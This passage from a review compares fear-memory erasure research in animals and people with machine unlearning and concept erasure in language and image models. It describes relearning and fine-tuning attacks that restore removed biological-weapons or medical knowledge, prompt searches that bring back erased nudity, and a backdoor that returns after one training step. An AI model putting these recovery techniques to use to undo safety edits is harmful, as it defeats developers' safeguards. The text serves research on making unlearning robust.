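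Cahill and colleagues conclude that retrieval-extinction doesn't require an unstable memory, but *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* contradicts this. If Cahill and colleagues are right, a reminder followed by a pause may simply make extinction more effective. The fear would return less often because the animal had learned more strongly or more generally that it was safe, and the original memory might be unchanged.

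The long list of conditions also makes the reconsolidation hypothesis hard to refute. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* notes that researchers cannot directly observe whether a person's memory has become unstable. Researchers who find no effect can therefore always suppose that their reminder was too short, too familiar or too late. The hypothesis would be easier to test if they had a sign of instability to check before knowing whether the treatment had worked.

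### Propranolol and other drugs

Propranolol, a common drug for high blood pressure, blocks some of the receptors for adrenaline and noradrenaline. It is much safer than anisomycin, so researchers can give it to people. In 2009, Merel Kindt and colleagues in Amsterdam gave it to volunteers before reminding them of a fear they had learned in the laboratory. The next day, the volunteers no longer startled more strongly at the picture that had predicted a shock, and the response did not return in further tests. They still knew that the picture had come with shocks, so the treatment removed at most their emotional response to it.

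Later results were mixed. Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, cite two experiments in people that found lasting amnesia after propranolol and three that failed to replicate it. They also cite a success in people with a phobia of spiders. Chalkia and colleagues found that propranolol reduced fear only while it was active.

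Luyten and colleagues tried to produce the effect in rats, where the published results had looked much stronger. They preregistered and ran seven experiments, four with propranolol, two with rapamycin, and one with anisomycin and cycloheximide. One propranolol experiment exactly repeated a well-known experiment that had succeeded. The last experiment used the same training and reminder as Nader and colleagues but injected the drugs under the skin instead of into the amygdala.

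The drugged rats did not freeze significantly less than the others on the later test in any of the experiments. Luyten and colleagues also pooled the results in a Bayesian analysis and found that the data were about ten times as probable if the drugs caused no amnesia as if they did.

Too little of the drugs may have reached the relevant neurons. They clearly affected the body, since rats given anisomycin, cycloheximide or rapamycin gained less weight. Cycloheximide also impaired the memory of extinction in a group of six rats, compared with six that received an inactive injection, so it could interfere with storage. But when Luyten and colleagues gave the same dose right after the original training, which should have weakened the new fear, the rats froze *more* the next day.

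Elahi and colleagues report a similar division in their own laboratory, where they have consistently disrupted reconsolidation by infusing anisomycin into the brain, but not by injecting drugs into the rest of the body. The original finding by Nader and colleagues may therefore be sound even if the simpler treatments are unreliable. Luyten and colleagues suspect that reporting bias explains why so many published experiments with ordinary injections reported large effects. They knew of no published failures in rodents with fear of a tone, but other researchers had told them of failures, and some appeared in unpublished dissertations. *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice* has since added a series of null results for fear of a place, including one with anisomycin.

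### Extinction that resembles erasure

Quirk, Paré and colleagues (2010), in *Erasing fear memories with extinction training*, suggest that extinction alone might erase a fear memory if the timing is right. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats underwent extinction ten minutes, an hour or three days after learning a fear. With the two shorter delays, the fear hardly returned in any of the usual tests. Extinction this early may prevent the brain from storing the fear properly, which would be different from removing a stored memory.

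When fear is extinguished in rats about 16 days old, it doesn't return in a different room or after new shocks, as it does in rats about a week older. Jovanovic, Nylocks and Gamwell (2013), in *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development*, explain that extinction in the younger rats depends only on the amygdala, because the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus mature later. Without those regions, which normally inhibit the fear, extinction may have to change the memory itself.

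The missing renewal is weak evidence for erasure. Rats younger than about 18 days don't learn to fear a room. Jovanovic and colleagues count this in favour of erasure, but it could also explain the missing renewal without erasure, since a rat that takes little notice of which room it is in has no reason to show renewal even if its memory is intact. The missing response to new shocks may have a similar cause, because reinstatement in adults depends partly on fear of the room where the shocks occur. Stimulating labelled neurons with light would be a better test, as this recovered a fear that infant mice had lost through ordinary forgetting.

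Adult animals can tell rooms apart, so a failure of renewal is stronger evidence of erasure in them than in a 16-day-old rat. As the brain matures, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around some neurons. In *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure*, Gogolla, Caroni and colleagues (2009) used an enzyme to dissolve the nets in the amygdala of adult animals and then taught the animals a fear. Extinction now seemed to erase the fear, as it does in infants. The effect applied only to fears the animals learned after losing their nets, so the treatment offers no obvious way to remove an old one.

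Ordinary extinction in adults may also erase part of a memory. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that an extinguished response usually returns at less than full strength, and that extinction causes changes that look like weakened synapses where the fear is stored. This agrees with the Rescorla–Wagner example, in which the tone lost half of its association and the room suppressed the rest. Treatments such as retrieval-extinction might then increase how much of the memory is erased, without erasing all of it.

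### When a memory does not return

Guo and colleagues use spontaneous recovery, reinstatement and renewal as indicators of erasure. If the fear returns in any of them, some of the memory must have survived. If it returns in none, the memory may be gone, or researchers may not have tried a test that would bring the fear back. Jovanovic and colleagues describe mice for which an early test would have been misleading. The mice learned a fear at 29 days old, at the start of adolescence, and at first showed much less of it than younger mice did, but their fear was normal when researchers tested them two weeks later.

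Each failed test does make survival less likely. Suppose that $s$ is the probability that the memory survives and $d$ the chance that a given test would reveal a surviving memory. If the test finds nothing, the probability of survival becomes

$$\frac{s(1-d)}{s(1-d)+(1-s)}.$$

If the probability that a memory survives a treatment starts at 50%, and a test that detects 80% of surviving memories finds nothing, the probability falls to about 17%. Three independent tests of this quality that all found nothing would lower it from 50% to 0.8%. But the usual tests are not independent. If a treatment leaves an inhibition so strong that it works in every room and doesn't fade, tests for renewal and spontaneous recovery will both miss the memory for the same reason, so the second result adds little evidence. The detection rate $d$ is also unknown for a new treatment, and no number of tests with $d$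 below 1 can bring the probability to zero.

When a fear does not return after treatment, this supports a claim about the patient's future behaviour, but more evidence is needed to show that the brain no longer contains the memory. It is still reasonable to treat non-recovery as evidence of erasure, because the same tests first showed that ordinary extinction leaves the memory in place, so it matters if a treatment passes all of them. For a patient, a fear that nothing in ordinary life can revive is also practically the same as one that has been erased.

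Researchers who require physical evidence want to find the brain changes that store the memory and show that they have disappeared. This is also difficult, because they may look at the wrong changes. In the amnesic mice, the labelled neurons had lost their usual extra synaptic strength, yet activating them with light still brought the fear back. Guo and colleagues describe rats that learned to associate a shock with light stimulation of the nerve fibres that carry sound to the amygdala. Weakening these connections with one pattern of light made the fear disappear, and strengthening them with another brought it back. Unless the second pattern taught the rats the fear again, the memory had survived even though the connections that seemed to store it had been weakened.

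Suppose an image model has been edited to erase churches. Someone who accepts behavioural evidence would require that the model still not produce churches when given different prompts or deliberately chosen starting noise, or after its weights are rounded or it is trained on unrelated data. They would also require that it relearn churches no faster than a model retrained without them. Someone who requires physical evidence would also want to know where the original model stored churches, and to see that the edited weights reveal no more about them than the retrained model's weights do.

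## Attempts to remove a concept completely, and their cost

The surest example of a model without a concept is one trained without any examples of it. Nobody has trained Stable Diffusion without images of churches, but several groups have trained language models without text on a chosen subject. These models show how a model that never learned a subject performs on the tests that erased models fail.

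### Models that never saw the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. Filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The difference was even clearer with fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly disabled "circuit breaking", a safeguard that uses small adapters to scramble a model's representations of the unwanted subject, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.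 Unrelated training therefore didn't restore knowledge that the models had never had, so when it restores knowledge in an erased model, that is evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed.

One probe could overstate how much knowledge remains in an unlearned model, because it also raised the scores of filtered models, which lacked that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the representations in several layers and tuned the disturbance on 32 questions until the model answered them correctly. The filtered models then scored higher on other multiple-choice questions, but not when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers suspect that the disturbance made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general. Such skill can raise scores considerably without knowledge of the subject, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full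 benchmark.

The filtered models could use the missing information when the prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not. A model that can't answer with the abstract in the prompt has probably lost more than the facts, so this open-book test may help to distinguish a model that is blocked from answering from one that only lacks the facts. No defence, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning and open-book questions together.

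The group also added documents with false biology to the training data, to do more than withhold knowledge from the models. This was no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the documents still familiarised them with the subject.

### Relearning compared with real ignorance

Filtering the training data provides a comparison that most relearning tests lack, a model that never learned the subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measured how many fine-tuning steps a model needed to match an unfiltered one on the removed subject. A strictly filtered model needed 350 steps, while a model unlearned with RMU needed 50, or 86% fewer. A model trained with a weaker filter needed 325 steps, 7% fewer than the strictly filtered model, possibly because the filter let some of the subject through.

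During training, the paper's own method, SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking), steers what the model learns about the subject into a reserved group of weights, which the developer later removes. This model also needed 350 steps to relearn the subject, so by this measure nothing was left. But it was somewhat worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, and that alone might slow relearning. The developer must also decide before training what to remove.

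The savings depend heavily on how much the comparison model already knows about the concept. A model trained without medical documents, for instance, still knows some medicine, because news stories and biographies also contain medical words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model filtered by document needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one unlearned with RMU, and a model filtered by token needed 13 times as many. The savings after RMU are thus 33% by the first comparison and 92% by the second.

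Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made a model relearn even more slowly than a filtered one. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and, at every fiftieth step of pretraining, took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents. At about a billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's loss on text from PubMed, a medical database. The model with gradient ascent needed 2.09 million, so its savings are about −1,900%, even though only this model had processed the medical documents during pretraining. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a concept is absent, as with the rats that relearned a fear more slowly than untrained ones.

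The filtered model's 0.10 million tokens are not directly comparable to the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments measured different things. PubMed text has a regular style, and the unfiltered model was not fine-tuned on it. Some of the filtered model's quick progress probably came from learning that style, which is much easier than learning the answers to factual questions.

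A model's loss before fine-tuning is also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it needs to relearn what was removed. Training programs keep running averages of past gradients to set the size of each step. When Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and gradient ascent share these averages, the PubMed loss of a 224-million-parameter model ended up 25.2 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 8.1 when the averages were separate. Yet the model with shared averages caught up after 2.5 times as much fine-tuning as a filtered model needed, while the one with separate averages took 3.4 times as much.

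### Copying only the behaviour

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) makes an unusually clean comparison of deletion and suppression using distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher had never trained on the forget set. One student started from the weights of a model that had trained on it, and another started from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost exactly.

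The researchers then fine-tuned all three networks on the forgotten subject. The student with the old weights recovered it quickly, while the student with random weights relearned it slowly, at about the same rate as the teacher. The two students had behaved almost identically before fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what their weights already contained.

This is a problem for any method that trains a model towards a desired output. The answers of a model that never saw the data are about as good a target as a developer could have, yet training towards them left the knowledge in place. Gradient descent changes the weights only until the outputs match, and when it starts from a model that has the knowledge, a small change is often enough. A student with random weights starts without the knowledge and learns only what it needs to imitate the teacher. If the teacher's outputs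 contain no trace of the subject, training does not push the student to learn it. Distillation had the same advantage over lighter edits in Kodama and colleagues' logic networks.

A fresh student requires a new training run, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise. They unlearned the subject, added noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, and distilled the unlearned model into the noisy copy. More noise makes the result more robust, but the student then needs more training to recover its other abilities. The weight-space remedies for image classifiers also worked by moving the weights far from their original values. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the distillation experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the result holds at larger scales.

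One member of the team has since come to doubt that robust unlearning is possible with little compute. In this person's view, training compresses everything into weights that serve many purposes, so removing one ability means rebuilding much of what supports the others, and the compute required grows with the amount of rebuilding. Real removal would therefore require serious damage to the network, though such damage wouldn't guarantee it.

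The argument is plausible for a subject the model learned in pretraining, but it is an intuition based on the failure of existing methods, not a proof. Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays appear to be an exception, since methods that need little compute seem to have mostly removed these isolated facts.

### Exact deletion by formula

Cheap and exact deletion is possible if the developer gives up ordinary training. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, built image classifiers whose weights come from formulas. A fixed set of 544 hand-designed filters first turns each picture into a list of numbers $\phi$, and a linear layer $W$ turns that list into a score for each class. With $y$ as the correct label,

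$$G=\sum \phi\phi^{\top},\qquad B=\sum \phi y^{\top},\qquad W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}B.$$

The term $\lambda I$ keeps the weights from growing too large. The labelled pictures affect the weights only through the two sums, so deleting a picture means subtracting its contribution from each sum and solving again. For example, if three pictures have single features of 1, 2 and 3 and targets of 1, 2 and 6, and $\lambda$ is zero, then $G=14$, $B=23$ and $W\approx1.64$. Subtracting the third picture's contributions of 9 and 18 leaves $G=5$ and $B=5$, so $W=1$, the same weight that the first two pictures give without the third.

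The full system also chooses $\lambda$ by a validation test and guesses labels for unlabelled pictures, and a deletion could change any of these choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how far each score can move and recheck only the choices close enough to change. In 2,400 deletion requests on three datasets, the result matched retraining every time, apart from rounding error.

The system with hand-designed filters was much less accurate than an ordinary trained network, correctly classifying 49% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, compared with about 93%. Replacing the filters with a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee then covered only the data used after pretraining. UCE has a similar limit in image models because its formula covers only the tables that process the prompt.

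Exact deletion also doesn't hide which records were deleted, because an attacker with both the old and new models could usually identify them.

### Why outputs cannot settle the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for ordinary trained networks, no score based on outputs can establish that a concept has been deleted. Someone could take a network that behaves exactly as desired, add all the original network's hidden features to one of its layers, and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The outputs and any scores based on them would stay the same, even though the network would now contain all the old features.

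The network can't use features while their connections are zero, but training can quickly change those connections. The gradient for each one is the feature's activity multiplied by the error at the output, and this product is generally not zero when the network gets a forgotten example wrong.

They tried 14 methods of making a small network forget the digit 3 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained five networks without any 3s for comparison. Almost every method brought accuracy on 3s to zero, including simply deleting the output for "3". They then probed the networks' internals in two ways. The first probe refits the last layer on all ten digits. The second fits a single linear map from the edited network's hidden features back to the original's and checks how many 3s it recovers. The table gives accuracy on 3s in percent.

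| Network | Ordinary test | Last layer refitted | Features mapped back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Retrained without 3s | 0.0 | 95.3 | 58.6 |
| Output for "3" deleted | 0.0 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0.0 | 96.8 | 93.3 |
| Further training on other digits | 0.0 | 97.7 | 84.1 |
| Projection edit | 0.0 | 78.6 | 18.9 |

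After its last layer is refitted, a network trained without any 3s recognizes 95.3% of them. It had already learned about curves and strokes from the other digits, and the refitting supplied the rest. Without the retrained network for comparison, a researcher could easily have mistaken that figure for evidence that a memory had survived. Mapping the features back distinguishes the networks much better. The retrained networks scored between 47% and 71%, while most of the approximate methods scored between 84% and 97%.

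Part of that gap may arise because an edited network starts from the original's weights, which should make its features easier to map back regardless of what it has forgotten. A useful check would be to train a second network on all ten digits from different starting weights. If it also scored well below 97%, the gap would be weaker evidence about the digit 3.

The projection edit removes the directions that best distinguish 3s from other digits, and it scores well below the retrained networks because it erases features that a network trained without 3s would still have. By the strictest standard of deletion, this is also a failure. None of the approximate methods matched the retrained networks on every probe.

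A second experiment tested backdoors, in which an attacker adds a mark to some training pictures so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the mark appears. For three kinds of mark, editing the last layer or a middle layer reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. After the last-layer edit, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 marked pictures raised the rate to between 76% and 100%. The same step left a network that had never had the backdoor at 1% to 2%, so almost none of the recovery came from new learning.

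Retraining did worse than the edit on the ordinary test. The researchers assumed that the defender had found only a tenth of the marked pictures. When a network was retrained without those, the mark still worked in 76% to 100% of cases, because the network had learned from the marked pictures that remained.

### Edits that are harder to reverse

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation of why relearning undoes ordinary edits so easily. A language model's representations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. The paper calls these the dominant and minor components. Gradient-based unlearning mostly changes the dominant ones, and so does relearning. In a simplified linear analysis, the share of the edit that relearning reverses along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is about

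$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time relearning has reversed 95% of the edit along the first, it has reversed about 3% along the second.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the dominant components from the representations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the edit mainly affects the remaining components. A related method, CIR, removes dominant components from the gradient instead. The researchers applied Deeb and Roger's held-out test to both methods, using the dates of twentieth-century events. The scores are percentages.

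| Method | Held-out dates, before relearning | Held-out dates, after relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | not tested | 65.1 |
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 30.8 | 54.9 | 52.0 |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7 | 37.4 | 57.1 |
| RMU with both | 31.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Across three datasets and two base methods, MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by 0.7 to 9.4 points. But a control experiment supports the idea behind both methods. On questions about computer security, removing the 32 leading directions before calculating the loss reduced accuracy after relearning to 31.6%, while removing 32 random directions left it at 37.6%, about the same as removing none.

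A score of 33.7%, not far above guessing, could mean that the dates are mostly gone or that they are only blocked, and the paper's experiments don't distinguish the two. The paper's theory is that the resistance arises because relearning is weak along minor components, where a block would be just as hard to reverse as a deletion. The paper also suggests that minor components hold details specific to each text, so changing them might destroy the dates themselves.

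*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) focuses on protecting what the model should keep. It records a layer's activations for pictures of the unwanted concept and finds the main directions in which they vary. Along each direction, the edit may act freely within the middle 90% of values, and the method protects the ranges on either side. If the edit changes a weight by 0.1 and the protected activations lie between 2 and 5, the layer's output can shift by at most 0.5. BARRIER calculates such limits for whole ranges and penalises large ones, whereas UCE protects only a list of concepts chosen in advance.

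The guarantee covers the preserved concepts, and Miksa and colleagues state that it doesn't show whether the target has gone. After their method erased nudity from Stable Diffusion, a learned word recovered it in 13.7% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk's word search in 37.9%. A learned word recovered it in 86.3% of cases after ESD and 4.2% after STEREO. Miksa and colleagues' edit also made generated pictures less like real ones, raising a standard measure of the difference from 14.1 to 16.6.

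Their analysis shows that an edit can change the unwanted concept and leave the others intact when its activations clearly differ from theirs. If the activations overlap, protecting the other concepts more strongly limits how much of the unwanted one the edit can erase.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Lu and colleagues had found that the image models which best resisted recovery were also the worst at drawing other concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage with 5,056 prompts about 79 everyday objects in various sizes, colours and materials. It tested six methods, including ESD, UCE and SPM. Accuracy on concepts the models should have kept fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the largest drops for concepts similar to the target. The erased concepts and their variants still appeared in 23% to 34% of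 the pictures.

The edits were therefore both too broad and too narrow. Erasing "blue couch" left the models unable to draw a blue chair, yet they could still draw a red bird after "bird" was erased. Attributes such as colour also moved to the wrong object, so a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce blue plants. Erasing "vehicle" usually left cars and bicycles intact, although a developer who erases a general word may not always want every example of it removed.

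Damage to other concepts does not show that an edit has removed anything. SPM deletes nothing and only adds a small adapter, yet of the six methods it did the most harm to other concepts and erased the targets least well.

Finding out how much damage is unavoidable requires comparing the edited model with a retrained one. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) does this for an image classifier that had to forget half its training pictures of couches. The table shows accuracy in percent.

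| Model | Deleted couches | Kept couches | New couches | All kept pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 94.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 99.4 |

After gradient ascent, the classifier scored 98.6% overall but no longer recognized a third of the couch pictures it was supposed to retain. It did slightly worse on those than on the couch pictures it was supposed to forget. The edit had apparently not changed the model's memory of particular pictures, and had only made it less likely to answer "couch".

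Dolgova and Stich show why the damage mostly affects examples similar to the target. In a linear model, gradient ascent on one example $x_f$ adds an error to another example $x_q$ that grows with the square of their overlap, $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2$. The added error is 81 times as large for an example with an overlap of 0.9 as for one with an overlap of 0.1.

Much of this damage is avoidable. Gradient ascent and random labels push the model towards answers that a retrained model wouldn't give. Dolgova and Stich instead train a small network on the kept pictures most similar to the deleted ones, and use its predictions as the target. Their method, Local Teacher Distillation, came much closer to the retrained model and took about a seventh as long as retraining. But Lee and colleagues' first student matched a retrained model's answers almost perfectly and still had the knowledge in its weights.

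Some of the decline in related knowledge comes from the concept's absence rather than from editing the model. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model was never edited, yet its loss on questions was higher than the unfiltered model's by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. The filter had removed a fifth of the training text, some of which must have taught biology too. An erasure method that left biology untouched would therefore keep knowledge that a model trained without medical texts would lack.

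### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

A more general argument is that no edit can completely remove a concept from a model that can combine other concepts it has learned. An image model trained without any pictures of churches could still draw a long stone hall with a tower, pointed windows and a cross on the roof if someone asked for those features. Preventing this would mean removing towers, windows and crosses as well.

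The argument gets some support from the networks trained without 3s, which learned nearly enough from other digits to recognise a 3, and from the filtered language models, which answered questions about a passage on a subject missing from their training. In both cases, however, the missing information came from outside the network, either from labelled 3s or from the passage itself.

The red bird in Saha and colleagues' benchmark is weaker support than it seems, because the prompt still contained the word "bird". The model didn't need to assemble a bird from wings and feathers. The simplest explanation is that the edit covered the plain phrase but missed the longer one.

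The argument also fails for arbitrary facts, such as the randomly chosen birth year of an invented person, which a model can't derive from its other knowledge. Van Gogh's style is somewhere in between, because a user can describe thick, swirling brushstrokes but would have trouble describing everything that makes a picture look like his.

An edited model still stores how the parts of a church fit together if it can draw one from the word "church" and random noise. If the user has to list the parts and say where each one goes, most of that information is in the prompt. A fair test would check whether the edited model needs as detailed a description as a model trained without churches. Even a model that passed would sometimes draw a building that most people would call a church, so a developer who must prevent such pictures would still have to check the output.
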